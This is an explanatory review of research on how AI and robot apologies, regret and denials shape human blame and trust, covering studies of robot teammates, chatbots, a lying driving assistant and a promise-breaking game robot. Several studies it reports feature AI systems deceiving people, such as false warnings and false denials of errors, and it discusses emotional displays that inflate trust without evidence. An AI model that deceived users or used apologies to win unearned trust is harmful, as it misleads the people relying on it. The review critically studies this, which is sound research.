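# How displayed emotion from AI systems affects human judgments of blame and trust

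## Displayed emotion, blame and trust: the basic ideas

An AI system displays emotion when its words, voice, face or gestures make it appear to feel something. Chatbots apologise and express sympathy, some robots plead, and many systems sound confident. Researchers in psychology, computer science and philosophy study how these displays affect the blame people assign when a system causes harm, the punishment or forgiveness that follows, and people's trust in the system and its maker.

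A shop owner asks an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, to remove duplicate entries from her customer records. The agent deletes four months of orders that have no backup. It then writes that it is deeply sorry, understands how much work she has lost, and should have checked before running the command. From this message she learns that the orders are gone and, if the account is accurate, which step destroyed them. It is much less clear whether the regret should change her view of the agent or of the company that sells it.

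The definition leaves open whether the system feels anything. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) point out in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* that researchers still dispute whether current AI systems are conscious. The public is divided too. Of their 410 American participants, 57% allowed at least some possibility that ChatGPT has conscious experiences, though the median rating was only 6 on a scale from 1 to 100. Whether an agent has feelings matters less for judging its reliability than one might expect, because a signal can be good evidence without any feeling behind it, as a smoke alarm's noise is good evidence of smoke. Nor does real feeling make a signal reliable. Someone who apologises for everything may feel distress each time, but their apologies are still poor evidence of fault.

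### Social responses to machines

In the early 1990s Clifford Nass and his colleagues proposed that Computers Are Social Actors (CASA): people apply social rules such as politeness to computers without meaning to, even though they know they are dealing with machines. In their 1994 experiment a desktop computer taught Stanford students some facts, tested them, and praised its own teaching. Ten students then rated the computer at its own keyboard, and ten others rated it on an identical machine in another room. The first group gave kinder ratings, 5.6 against 4.5 on a ten-point index. People are similarly kinder about a teacher's lessons when the teacher asks them than when a third party does.

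Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the procedure with 132 people and found no difference between the groups (5.7 in both). Heyselaar suggests that people respond socially only to technology that is still new to them, but also notes that participants who were used to cloud computing may have assumed the first computer could access ratings typed into the second, and so given polite ratings on both.

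The 1994 computer was deliberately plain. It had no voice or face, called itself "this computer", and used no language that suggested emotions. A chatbot gives people far more cues to respond to. Conversation is among the strongest cues that something has a mind, according to *The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs*, a paper on the tendency to see human traits in language models. Even infants infer agency from conversation, an effect researchers have studied in one-year-olds using a fur-covered box that answers an adult's speech with beeps. *Talking Past the Machine* (2026), on dialogue between people and AI, reports that users judge polite systems more trustworthy even though nothing social lies behind the politeness. People are therefore likely to respond socially to the agent's apology, but Heyselaar's result is evidence against treating that response as automatic or permanent.

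### Agency and experience

How people respond also depends on what kind of mind they think something has. In *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) collected 2,399 online surveys in which people compared pairs drawn from 13 characters, including an infant, a dog, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. Each survey covered one mental capacity, such as feeling pain or planning, or one personal judgment about the characters. The capacities fell into two groups, experience (hunger, fear, pain, joy and other feelings) and agency (self-control, morality, memory, planning and thought).

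The two dimensions correlated with different moral attitudes. How much people thought a character deserved punishment for causing a death correlated much more strongly with its agency (0.82) than with its experience (0.22). Reluctance to harm a character correlated much more strongly with its experience (0.85) than with its agency (0.26). These correlations cover only 13 characters, one of them a machine, so they are only a guide to what might happen with AI systems.

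People generally see language models as having moderate agency and hardly any experience, according to *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors*. In a study by Colombatto and colleagues, participants gave ChatGPT an average of 59 out of 100 for capacities related to intelligence and 12 for those related to experience. An emotional apology therefore implies the capacity that people are least willing to attribute to the agent. If the shop owner believes the apology, she may treat the agent more gently. But a good apology also implies memory, self-knowledge and a grasp of right and wrong. These are forms of agency, and they could make the agent seem more deserving of punishment. The distinction between agency and experience doesn't show which effect is stronger.

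There is some causal evidence that perceived experience and perceived agency have separate effects. *Perception of experience influences altruism and perception of agency influences trust* reports experiments in which people played money games with bots. The experiments varied the bot's picture or a description of its mind. Perceived experience influenced how generously people treated a bot, and perceived agency influenced how much they trusted it.

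### How people arrive at blame

Blame is the judgment that an agent is at fault for a harm. In *A Theory of Blame*, Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014) describe it as the result of a series of questions, where each answer determines the next question. A person notices an event that breaks a norm and asks whether an agent caused it. If no agent did, the person may be angry or sad but has no one to blame. If an agent did, the person asks whether it acted intentionally. If the act was intentional, the person considers the agent's reasons, which may justify the act or make it worse. A doctor who amputates a limb to save a patient, for example, has a justifying reason. If the act was unintentional, the person asks whether the agent had an obligation to prevent the event and the capacity to do so, which includes being able to foresee it.

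A study that Malle and colleagues discuss shows how much a person's capacity to prevent harm can affect blame. A prankster tries to hide someone's ring in a shampoo bottle and drops it down the shower drain. Participants gave her 7.9 on a blame scale from 1 to 9. When a second person caused the same loss on purpose, the prankster's rating fell to 5.6. When the second person caused it by accident and the prankster could have foreseen this, her rating was 7.2.

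Unlike anger, blame needs grounds. People can be angry without knowing why, but someone who says "he deserves blame" and can't give a reason has broken a social rule. A later statement of the theory, *Cognitive Blame Is Socially Shaped*, adds that communities set standards of evidence for blame and expect people to meet them. Others can therefore check a judgment of blame against the facts about cause, intention, obligation and capacity.

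The agent presumably deleted the shop's orders unintentionally, so blame depends on who should have prevented the deletion and who could have. The agent could have made a copy first. The company could have built it to ask before deleting anything, and the owner could have kept a backup. Malle and colleagues also hold that an agent is eligible for blame only if it can understand norms, remember them and adjust its behaviour accordingly. Whether an AI agent qualifies is debatable. When the agent says "I should have checked", it implies that it had both the obligation and the capacity to prevent the deletion, and it leaves out the roles of the company and the owner and the question of whether it is eligible for blame.

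Emotional information can also affect another step in the path by making a robot seem to act more intentionally, both in people's explicit ratings and in measures of brain activity, according to *Neural dynamics of mental state attribution to social robot faces*. An observer would then ask about the robot's motives, which it may not have, instead of whether it could have prevented the outcome.

In this theory, remorse and apology come after blame, as steps towards reconciliation. They can repair a relationship without changing the facts on which the blame rested. Malle and colleagues leave open the empirical question of whether emotion is strong enough to make people skip or badly distort the steps that lead to blame. Wanting to punish is different from blaming, and Lee, Ruijten and colleagues (2021), in *People May Punish, Not Blame, Robots*, measured the two separately in their experiments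 with emotional and unemotional robots. The shop owner might blame the agent, see no point in punishing a program, and want her money back from the company.

### What remorse tells another person

According to Kureha's *On the moral permissibility of robot apologies* (2023), someone who apologizes acknowledges that they did the act, that it was wrong, and that they are responsible for it. Someone who says "I am sorry that you had a bad day" acknowledges none of these. Philosophers of language add a sincerity condition, which requires that the speaker actually regrets the act. *AI Apology* (Harland, Dazeley and colleagues, 2024), a review of research on apologies by AI systems, lists twelve components of an effective apology, including regret, a promise of reform, an offer of repair, and following through on the promise and the offer. In its example, a café server who is looking at a phone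 spills coffee over a customer's book. The server admits to having been careless, feels awful, promises to keep the phone away and replaces the book.

The customer has learned that the server knows what went wrong. The server also admitted it despite the embarrassment and the price of a book, which someone who did not care would have had less reason to do. Someone who feels awful about an accident also has a motive to avoid the next one, and will still remember it on the next shift.

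A language model can produce the same sentences with none of this behind them. It often apologizes when a user complains, even if the complaint is mistaken, so the apology may not mean that the model has recognized a fault. An accurate diagnosis of the error is better evidence, because the user can check it against a log of what the agent did. Expressing regret takes only a few more words of output. The model has no wages or standing to lose, and Kureha cites the argument that robots cannot suffer and so cannot be punished. If the apology comes with a refund, the company bears the cost.

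The link between an apology and better conduct is even weaker. Writing "I am sorry" does not change the model's parameters, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. The record of the error may affect what the model does next in the same conversation, but a new conversation may start without that record. Lasting change requires a stored memory, a new safeguard or further training. Without one of these, the model may promise not to repeat the error even though nobody has acted to prevent it.

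Developers could restore some of these links. Suppose an agent expressed regret only when an internal check had found a mistake, and then recorded the mistake and blocked the command that caused it. Its apology would be good evidence that it had detected the mistake and acted to prevent a repeat, whether or not it felt sorry.

Kureha argues that present robots cannot bear responsibility. The main worry is that a robot that accepts it hides the people and organisations who can. Kureha still thinks some robot apologies are permissible, partly because the harm differs so much from case to case. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) provides some evidence for the worry. In the study, 180 people read scenarios based on real incidents and divided responsibility for moral violations by AI systems among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. The AI received only about 8% on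 average and the company 35%, but participants who saw more mind in the AI assigned more to the AI and less to the company. That part of the study was correlational, so it cannot show that seeing a mind caused the shift, and none of the study concerned apologies.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust is a person's willingness to be vulnerable to what another will do. Research on AI usually measures it with a questionnaire. Reliance is what the person does with a system's output, such as taking its advice or letting it run a command. Drawing on earlier work on organisations, Harland and colleagues divide trustworthiness into three parts: ability (being competent at the task), benevolence (meaning well towards the person who trusts) and integrity (keeping to acceptable principles, such as honesty). The deleted orders are evidence about the agent's ability, while an expression of sorrow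 bears mostly on its benevolence. The shop owner may therefore conclude that the agent means well and still have no reason to give it her records again.

People who say they trust an AI more do not always follow its advice more. Colombatto and colleagues asked participants 40 times which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, each time then showing them an answer that supposedly came from ChatGPT. Participants who thought ChatGPT more conscious also said they trusted its advice more in general (a correlation of 0.25), but they were no more likely to change their answers to match it. If anything, they were slightly less likely to do so (−0.10). Ratings of ChatGPT's intelligence, by contrast, correlated strongly with taking its advice. The experimenters did not vary how the chatbot came across, so the result concerns beliefs participants already held. It is still a reason to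 be cautious about any study that measures the effect of an emotional display by questionnaire alone.

Whether trust or reliance is good depends on how reliable the system is. Trust is calibrated when it matches that reliability. A user who trusts the system too much (overtrust) risks harm, and one who trusts it too little (undertrust) misses out on a useful tool.

### A test for distortion

When an emotional display changes a judgment, the distortion is the part of the change that goes beyond what the display's information about the thing judged supports. If the display carries no such information, the whole change is distortion. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, makes this definition exact.

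Suppose there are two kinds of agent, equally common. Sound agents err on 5% of tasks and faulty agents on 30%. The shop owner cannot tell which kind she has, so she starts at 50%. Her agent then makes an error, which is six times as likely from a faulty agent:

P(faulty | error) = (0.5 × 0.30) / (0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.05) ≈ 0.86

Now the agent apologises. If both kinds always apologise after an error, the apology is equally likely from either and the figure stays at 86%. Suppose instead that sound agents apologise after 90% of their errors and faulty agents after 45%. The apology is then twice as likely from a sound agent, and the figure falls:

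P(faulty | error, apology) = (0.5 × 0.30 × 0.45) / (0.5 × 0.30 × 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.90) = 0.75

The same result appears in a count of 1,000 agents of each kind, each doing one task:

| What the agent does | Sound agents | Faulty agents | Share that are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errs | 50 | 300 | 86% |
| Errs and apologises | 45 | 135 | 75% |
| Errs and does not apologise | 5 | 165 | 97% |

With these unequal rates, an owner who lowers her estimate of the chance that the agent is faulty from 86% to 75% has read the apology correctly. If she goes back to 50%, she has let it cancel the error altogether, which would be right only if sound agents apologised six times as often as faulty ones. She then expects errors on 17.5% of future tasks when she should expect them on about 24%, so she will hand over work that she ought to check. An apology can also mislead her into undertrust. If both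 kinds of agent always apologise, the apology should not change her estimate, but she may find it so oily that she becomes surer the agent is faulty.

The rates can change. If customers are more lenient toward agents that apologise, companies have a reason to train every agent to apologise, including the faulty ones. The apology then loses its value as evidence, but customers may keep responding to it as before.

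The calculation addresses only whether the agent is faulty. Blame for the lost orders depends on other facts, such as who had the duty to keep a backup, so an apology may help answer one question but not the other. Real users also seldom know the rates used in the calculation. An experimenter can avoid this problem by randomly choosing which participants see an emotional display and keeping the system's performance the same for all of them. The display then carries no information about reliability, so any difference between the two groups' judgments of reliability measures distortion. Participants who respond to the display may be relying on their experience of other people, whose regret often goes with better conduct. That can be a sensible way to judge an unfamiliar agent, but it can still give the wrong answer about a machine.

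## A robot teammate that says it is sorry after bad advice

*Trust repair in human-agent teams* (Kox, Kerstholt and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised experiment on regret in which a robot gives bad advice in a computer game.

The 66 participants, mostly students at the University of Twente in the Netherlands, played a mission in a game that resembled a first-person shooter. They were low on ammunition and had to get back to a base camp quickly while avoiding enemies. A robot teammate scouted for enemies and spoke to the participants through headphones. An experimenter in the next room operated the robot, though participants thought it acted on its own.

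The robot gave advice three times. It first reported enemies and advised taking shelter, which was right. Later it reported no enemies and advised moving forward, but an enemy appeared. He kept shouting while the edges of the screen turned red, and participants had to shoot him before they could go on. The robot soon admitted its mistake, then advised taking shelter again. Participants filled in a trust questionnaire after the good advice, after the attack, and after the third piece of advice, before they learned whether that advice was right. The questions covered the robot's competence, benevolence and integrity on seven-point scales, with statements such as "My buddy is honest".

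Every participant heard the robot say "The advice I gave you was wrong". Participants were randomly assigned to four groups. One group also heard the robot explain that it had misclassified the enemy because he was carrying an ally's weapon. Another heard "I am really sorry", a third heard both the explanation and the apology, and a fourth heard neither.

Average trust was 5.06 before the mistake, 4.01 after it and 4.44 after the message. The table shows how strong the evidence is that trust rose in each group after the message. A p-value is the probability of a change at least as large as the one observed if only chance were involved, and researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

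| What came with the admission | People | p-value for the change in trust |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14 | 0.199 |
| Explanation | 18 | 0.142 |
| Regret | 16 | 0.056 |
| Explanation and regret | 18 | below 0.001 |

Kox and colleagues conclude that expressing regret was crucial, because trust recovered significantly only when the robot did so. But only the group that heard both parts of the apology reached the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the group that heard regret alone came close.

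### Doubts about the recovery

After the attack but before any apology, the people who would hear both regret and an explanation already trusted the robot less than those who would hear only one. The game had been identical for everyone, so the gap presumably arose by chance, which happens easily in groups of 14 to 18. A group that scores unusually low once tends to score nearer the average next time, so some of this group's steep recovery would probably have happened without the apology. Even after the recovery, the group ended with lower trust than the group that had heard neither regret nor an explanation.

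A direct test of whether regret affected how trust changed over time was significant (p = 0.025). But the test used all three questionnaires, so the result reflects both the steeper fall and the steeper rise in trust in the regret groups.

Groups this small can also reveal only large effects. With 16 people in one group and 14 in the other, the group averages on a single rating have to differ by about three quarters of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely ratings spread) to be significantly different. With a difference that large, a random member of the more trusting group would give a higher rating than a random member of the other group about 70% of the time. A real but modest effect of regret would usually go undetected, and if it did reach significance, the measured effect would probably be larger than the real one.

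The results for reliance are less favourable to the apology. After each piece of advice, participants rated how likely they were to follow it. Their average rating fell from 6.09 for the second piece of advice, before they knew it was wrong, to 4.43 for the third. Neither the robot's expression of regret nor its explanation made a detectable difference. (The paper describes a six-point scale, which cannot produce an average of 6.09, so one of the two must be a mistake.) The ratings also measure only stated intentions, because participants didn't have to take shelter when the game resumed.

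Participants who found the robot more likeable had also trusted it more at the start (a correlation of 0.45), but the qualities that correlated with willingness to follow its advice were usefulness (0.53) and intelligence (0.29). Similarly, Colombatto and colleagues found that people took more advice from ChatGPT when they thought it intelligent, but not when they thought it conscious. The researchers in the robot study did not ask players whether they forgave the robot. A player could forgive an honest mistake and still check for enemies herself the next time.

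The robot performed identically for everyone, so any trust in its competence gained by saying "I am really sorry" was a distortion. But a player who believed the explanation would have learned something about when the robot fails, and would have had reason to trust it less around enemies with captured weapons and perhaps more elsewhere. Some participants told the experimenters afterwards that the explanation had made them more comfortable, while others became suspicious of a robot that seemed to be working at the limit of its abilities. These opposite reactions may have cancelled out in the average, so that the explanation alone appeared to have no effect. In a later experiment, *Trust violations due to error or choice* (2025), explaining an error did repair people's ratings of their partner's ability, benevolence and integrity, and it made no difference whether the partner was a human or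 a robot.

In *Maintaining Human-AI Trust*, a dissertation on this line of research, Kox (2025) says the goal is calibrated trust rather than as much trust as possible. The 2021 experiment did not measure how much trust the robot deserved after one good and one bad piece of advice. The robot's third piece of advice was good, so players would have done well to follow it, but they could not have known that.

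### The size of the effect across studies

Other experiments with robots have had mixed results. Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan reviewed them in *Having The Right Attitude* (2022) and counted three studies that found a robot's apologies repaired trust and three that found they did not.

In 2025 the same two researchers published a meta-analysis that combined the results of 22 studies with 3,763 participants. Each study compared a robot that tried to repair trust with one that did not. Hindi (2025) reports in *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* that apologies and explanations worked better than the other strategies, but that the overall effect of trying to repair trust was small. Esterwood describes the effect as statistically significant but too small to be practically meaningful.

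An effect can be both statistically significant and small because significance depends on the number of people as well as the size of the effect. Suppose one experiment split 3,763 people equally between a robot that apologized and one that did not. A difference in trust of about 0.06 standard deviations would be significant. With a difference that size, a random person who heard the apology would trust the robot more than a random person who did not about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if the apology had no effect. In a meta-analysis, the effect must be somewhat larger to be significant because the studies differ from one another, but it can still be too small for any user or designer to notice.

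Later papers often repeat how trust-repair strategies rank without reporting how large their effects are. In its review of earlier work, *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026), a study of robots that fail repeatedly, describes an apology combined with an explanation as among the most effective ways to repair trust. That agrees with the meta-analysis, but even the most effective strategies may repair only a little trust.

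A small average effect could also hide situations in which apologies matter more, and timing may make a difference. Kox and colleagues describe earlier research in which a robot's apology worked only if it came when the person next had to decide whether to trust the robot, not straight after the mistake. *When Robots Say No* (2025) reports that the timing of a repair attempt also affected how many people followed a robot out of a building in a simulated emergency. Following a robot to an exit is reliance, even in a simulation, so this is evidence that words can change behavior as well as questionnaire answers. A well-timed apology could therefore be dangerous if it persuades people to follow a robot that doesn't know the way out.

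Actions seem to repair trust better than words do. *A robot should compensate for its mistakes* (2025) reports an online experiment in which a robot repeatedly broke people's trust and then tried to repair it. Compensation was the most effective repair, increasing trust and willingness to work with the robot again and reducing discomfort. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* cites a finding that people trusted a robot more when it tried to fix a fault, even imperfectly, than when it did nothing. Both results fit the previous section's account of apologies. Trying to fix a fault shows that the robot can detect it and has some means of dealing with it, and compensation reduces the person's loss, while an expression of regret does neither.

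### People who credit robots with feeling

The effect of an apology may also depend on who hears it. In the study *Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025), people who were generally more trusting were more receptive to a robot's apologies. Beliefs about the robot's mind could matter too, since someone who thinks a robot can't feel anything has little reason to take "I'm sorry" as sincere.

The Michigan researchers tested this idea in a 2023 experiment with 400 people recruited online. Each participant worked in a virtual warehouse with a robot that fetched ten boxes. Participants compared the serial number on each box with the one on a monitor, then accepted or rejected the box. They gained a point for each correct decision and lost a point for each wrong one, and the highest scorers received a $5 bonus. Before the task, participants rated the robot's capacity to feel things (experience) and to form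 intentions and plans (agency).

The study had five groups of 80 participants. The robot made no errors with one group. With the other four, it brought the wrong box on its third, sixth and ninth attempts. After each error, depending on the group, it apologised ("I'm sorry I got the wrong box that time"), promised to do better, denied having picked the wrong box, or stayed silent. The researchers measured trust before each error and again after the robot's response.

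The more feeling participants attributed to the robot, the better its apologies protected their trust. The effect of promises depended less on perceived feeling. Beliefs about the robot's agency made no detectable difference to how well any of the strategies worked.

Denials also worked better on people who believed the robot could feel. The robot had brought the wrong box, so its apology was true and its denial was false, and participants could check this against the serial numbers in front of them. Believing that a robot can feel therefore seems to make people more receptive to what it says about its errors, whether or not that is accurate. The researchers suggest that this belief makes the robot seem sincere.

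The researchers did not vary how much feeling people saw in the robot, so the belief that it had feelings may not have caused the difference. People who attribute feelings to robots may also differ from others in other ways, although the analysis adjusted for their general tendency to trust. The researchers excluded and replaced 296 people who failed attention checks, a large number relative to the final sample of 400. They measured the trust people said they had, and did not analyse forgiveness or reliance.

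In its discussion, the paper suggests that designers could make apologies and denials more effective by encouraging people to see robots as capable of feeling. It also acknowledges the objection that this is deceptive, and the danger that people will keep trusting a robot that cannot do the job.

### What repeated apologies achieve

The value of an apology as evidence changes with repeated mistakes, even if the wording stays the same. *Robot* (2023), from the University of Michigan School of Information, describes another experiment by Esterwood and Robert, in which 240 people worked with a robot that made several mistakes. The researchers tested apologies, denials, explanations and promises, and after three mistakes none had fully restored people's view of the robot as trustworthy.

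*When Robots Say No* suggests more cautiously that the mistakes may have come too close together for trust to recover between them. Full recovery is also a strange standard for success, because three mistakes give people good reason to think a robot less reliable than they did at the start. An apology that fully restored their trust would probably leave them trusting the robot too much.

The warehouse experiment can be used to work out what a careful person should conclude. Suppose that half of the robots that apologise have had their fault corrected and will now bring the wrong box 5% of the time, while the other half still do so 30% of the time. The robot apologises after box 3. It then brings two correct boxes and a wrong one, which is about 3.3 times as likely if the fault remains:

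(0.70 × 0.70 × 0.30) / (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 3.3

The probability that the first apology came without a correction rises from 50% to about 77% by box 6, and to about 91% if the robot repeats the pattern up to box 9. Someone who takes the first apology as a hopeful sign and pays little attention to the third is reasoning well.

As a robot's mistakes accumulate, its apologies, explanations and promises become less able to restore people's belief in its ability and integrity, according to the literature review in *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), a proposal for detecting and repairing robot failures. The review adds that people lose more trust in a robot that breaks a promise than in one that fails again after a simpler attempt at repair. A promise to do better predicts how the robot will perform, so the person can see when it is broken, while "I'm sorry" makes no prediction that a later mistake could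 contradict.

The exception in the 400-person experiment was participants who attributed a lot of feeling to the robot. For them, apologies and denials kept working after repeated errors. The researchers present this as a way to make trust repair more resilient. But it is worrying for calibration, because these participants still gave weight to both responses when the robot's record had left its apologies with little value as evidence and its denials with even less.

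### Chatbots that make mistakes

Chatbots have no bodies and mostly communicate in writing, but they can express far more emotion in an apology than the robots in these experiments did. In *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested how such emotion affects people's willingness to help a chatbot that has failed.

The study's 244 participants, who knew they were working with an AI, labelled 20 pictures of things such as buses, owls and fruit. The chatbot suggested a label for each picture. Its first 12 suggestions were right and its last eight were wrong. It then discussed its poor performance with the participant over four rounds of conversation. It apologised, attributed its performance to a dusty workplace, poor cooling and long hours, and promised to do better. For half of the participants it expressed sorrow, self-blame and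 helplessness, and for the other half it described the same conditions in a neutral tone. The experimenters also varied whether the chatbot had a human name and picture and whether it used emojis.

Emotional language greatly increased participants' reported sympathy and related feelings, from 3.26 to 4.77 on a seven-point scale. Its effects on helping were smaller. Participants' stated willingness to help the chatbot, for instance by correcting a wrong label, rose from 3.76 to 4.11 on a five-point scale. They also offered more comfort during the conversation. Two raters scored their messages from 1 to 9, and the typical score was about 3.0 with the emotional chatbot and 2.2 with the neutral one (converted back from the logarithms that the researchers analysed). Scores of 1 to 3 meant that a message offered no comfort, so most people offered little even to the emotional chatbot.

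People actually comforted the chatbot but only said they would help it, and neither response is the same as trusting it. A person who corrects a chatbot's labels has noticed that they are wrong and is not relying on them, so this kind of help could even improve oversight. Li and colleagues did not measure trust, reliance or forgiveness. Because every chatbot apologised, they also could not test what difference an apology makes.

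The conversation may also have affected blame. One participant felt empathy for the AI and annoyance at whoever had failed to clean its workspace. No such person existed; the experimenters had programmed the mistakes and made up the story about dust. This single remark is weak evidence about emotional language, because the participant's chatbot used emojis but not the emotional wording. It does show that an explanation can lead people to blame someone who had nothing to do with the failure. Other participants resisted the emotional appeal. One said that if the chatbot was sad, it was because someone had programmed it to be.

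Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, compared different kinds of apology. They showed 162 people conversations in which a chatbot made a mistake with a fictional user called Alice. It gave her the wrong time for a reservation, suggested nursing or teaching as careers because she was a woman, or cited an article that did not exist. Participants then chose between two apologies nine times. The apologies were rote (just "I'm sorry"), explanatory (giving the cause of the mistake) or empathic (describing the trouble it might have caused Alice). The same successful correction followed each apology.

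Overall, people preferred explanatory apologies to empathic ones and liked rote ones least. The order depended on the mistake:

| Mistake | Preferred apology |
|---|---|
| Wrong reservation time | Explanatory, then empathic, then rote |
| Sexist career advice | Empathic over both of the others, with no clear difference between those two |
| Invented citation | No clear preference |

The explanation for the sexist advice was that the chatbot's assumption reflected stereotypes in its training data. Some participants took this as an excuse or an attempt to shift the blame. Yet the explanation was relevant to blame, because the company that trains a model chooses its data. The empathic apology left out the cause, and some participants found its empathy patronising, grovelling or fake. Many who chose the rote apology liked that it was short.

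People who saw less agency in chatbots were more likely to choose empathic apologies. This fits poorly with the idea that emotional apologies appeal mainly to people who see a mind in the machine. However, it doesn't contradict the warehouse experiment, which measured trust and found that beliefs about feeling mattered. Someone may find a sympathetic message more pleasant without thinking that the sender feels anything or will do better next time.

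Ashktorab and colleagues asked which apology people preferred, which is closer to measuring liking than trust. They also asked whether participants would trust the chatbot to answer correctly next time, but they compared kinds of mistake, not kinds of apology. Participants were more willing to trust it after the wrong reservation time than after the sexist advice or the invented citation.

An explanation could be most useful in the case of the invented citation. The chatbot told Alice that it generates answers from patterns in its training data without checking them in real time, and then gave her another reference. If she understood the explanation, she would look up the new reference before using it. In the script, she thanks the chatbot and says it sounds right.

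## A driving assistant that apologises for lying

The robots and chatbots in the previous experiments appeared to fail by mistake. Researchers call this a competence violation, a failure of ability. An integrity violation is a failure of honesty or principle, such as a lie or a broken promise. The difference matters for future trust because someone who lies may be able to give good advice but choose not to.

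Rogers, Webber and Howard (2023), in *Lying About Lying*, tested apologies for a lie. Their participants, 341 online and 20 in person, drove to a hospital in a simulation. A robotic assistant warned them that there were police ahead. There were none, as participants discovered when they had finished the drive. The assistant then responded in one of five ways:

| Response | Apologises? | Admits the deception? |
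|---|---|---|
| No apology | No | No |
| Bare "I am sorry" | Yes | No |
| Plain confession | Yes | Yes |
| Emotional apology | Yes, with strong feeling | Yes |
| Explanatory apology | Yes | Yes, with a reason |

Trust fell in every group, so no response fully repaired it. Press accounts say that the bare "I am sorry" repaired it best. *Deception in HRI and its Implications*, a review of experiments on deception in human-robot interaction (HRI) by Esposito, Rossi and Rossi (2024), appears to contradict them, describing trust after the bare apology as significantly lower than after the other responses. Both may be describing the same result. The researchers compared changes in trust, so the lower number could be a smaller loss, which the reviewers misread as a lower level of trust. Neither the press accounts nor the review gives the size of the difference.

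The lie affected how people drove. In person, 45% of participants obeyed the warning and kept their speed down, explaining that the assistant seemed to know more about the situation than they did. Online, 31% obeyed. (Esposito and colleagues write that only 11% of people exceeded the speed limit in a comparison without the assistant, but they probably mean that 11% kept to it, since otherwise the warning would have made people speed.) Participants drove before they heard any apology, so these results don't show whether an apology would have made them rely on the next warning.

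The difference between the responses appeared only online. Twenty people split evenly across five responses would leave four for each, too few to detect anything but a very large effect. The stakes were also imaginary. Someone whose real passenger had suffered because of a false warning might not be satisfied with "I am sorry", or might care much more about the reason.

### Lies that look like malfunctions

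A driver who finds no police on the road knows that the warning was false, but not whether the cause was a lie or a faulty sensor. "I am sorry" is compatible with both explanations, while an admission of deception rules out the faulty sensor. The bare apology may therefore have worked best because it let people mistake the lie for a malfunction and forgive it.

Other experiments suggest that people tend to assume a malfunction when a robot says something false. Esposito and colleagues describe a 2010 study by Elaine Short and others in which 73 students played rock-paper-scissors against a robot that cheated. In some games it misreported the result, which students mostly called a mistake or a programming flaw. In other games it changed its hand gesture after seeing the student's move. Students then described it as wanting to win and planning how to, and they judged its character more harshly.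 In another game, a robot secretly chose the winners of close rounds to even out the score, and the more suspicious players were also more inclined to think it was malfunctioning.

The five responses in the driving study help to separate the effect of apologising from the effect of confessing. Both a bare apology and silence about the false warning leave people free to blame a faulty sensor. If the bare apology did better than no apology, as the press accounts imply, people trusted the assistant more after hearing "I am sorry" without learning anything more about it. That gain would be a distortion, whereas the lower trust after a confession reflected accurate information about the assistant's honesty. All the groups had dealt with the same lying assistant, and those who heard a confession had the best grounds for judging it.

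There is no sign that strong emotion made up for the confession. Whether the assistant should have been the one to confess is a separate question. Esposito and colleagues argue that a robot can't, strictly speaking, deceive anyone, and that its developers are responsible for any deception it carries out. If they are right, even a full confession from the assistant leaves out whoever decided it should lie.

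### A broken promise in a game

The driving study compared different things the assistant could say after lying. *I Don't Believe You* (Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati, 2019) tested the malfunction explanation more directly by having a robot do the same thing to every participant and present it as either a mistake or a choice.

The 82 participants, aged 18 to 32, played a ten-round tablet game against a small humanoid robot called Echo. Players earned points by shooting asteroids. Occasionally a player received a power-up, which could either blast every asteroid on the screen or immobilise the opponent's spaceship for 15 seconds. Before the third round Echo promised not to immobilise the participant's ship, but it did so during the round.

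Echo's emotional reaction suggested whether it had meant to immobilise the participant. With about half of the participants it exclaimed "Oh no! I hit the wrong button!" and with the others "Yes! You're immobilized!" After the round it either apologised and said it wouldn't happen again, or denied having pressed the button. If a person shows dismay straight after an act, that is reasonable evidence of an accident. But the researchers had programmed both Echo's act and its reaction, so its dismay wasn't evidence that the act was accidental.

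Participants received a power-up of their own in the next round. They could get even by immobilising Echo, but this earned them only 58 points on average, compared with 90 for blasting the asteroids.

| Echo's reaction and later response | Participants | Immobilised Echo in the next round |
|---|---|---|
| Dismay, then an apology | 21 | 14% |
| Dismay, then a denial | 21 | 29% |
| Delight, then an apology | 20 | 30% |
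| Delight, then a denial | 20 | 60% |

Overall, 45% of participants retaliated after delight and 21% after dismay. An apology made a similar difference, with 22% retaliating after an apology and 44% after a denial. Many of those who immobilised Echo said afterwards that they had wanted to get back at it.

The trust questionnaire gives weaker evidence of the same pattern. At the end of the game, participants who had heard an apology for a mistake rated Echo 3.54 on a seven-point scale, and those who had heard an apology for a deliberate act rated it 2.88. The p-value was 0.042, but this was one of six comparisons between pairs of groups, so a result that close to the usual threshold could easily be due to chance.

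Participants also rated, out of seven, how strongly they agreed that Echo had lied to them. The average was 6.50 when Echo had celebrated and then apologised ("I promised I wouldn't, and I did"), and 5.05 when it had celebrated and then denied pressing the button. Although the denial was itself a lie, participants who heard it agreed less strongly that Echo had lied than those who heard Echo admit the truth. The average was also 5.05 when Echo apologised for pressing the wrong button.

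Sebo and colleagues attribute such results to how people weigh evidence about character. A mathematician who solves a hard problem and then gets a simple sum wrong still seems a good mathematician, but a student who cheats in one exam is remembered as a cheat. Admitting to a mistake therefore damages trust less than admitting to a lie. In an earlier study of human job candidates that the paper discusses, people trusted an accountant accused of not knowing the tax code more after an apology than after a denial. When the accusation was deliberately filing a false return, they trusted the accountant more after a denial.

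Denial has not worked consistently for robots. Echo's denial provoked the most retaliation after a deliberate act, although those participants' later trust ratings did not differ significantly from the other groups'. In the laboratory study *Would You Trust Me Now?*, a robot's denials caused more discomfort than its apologies or offers of compensation, whether it had failed in competence or in integrity.

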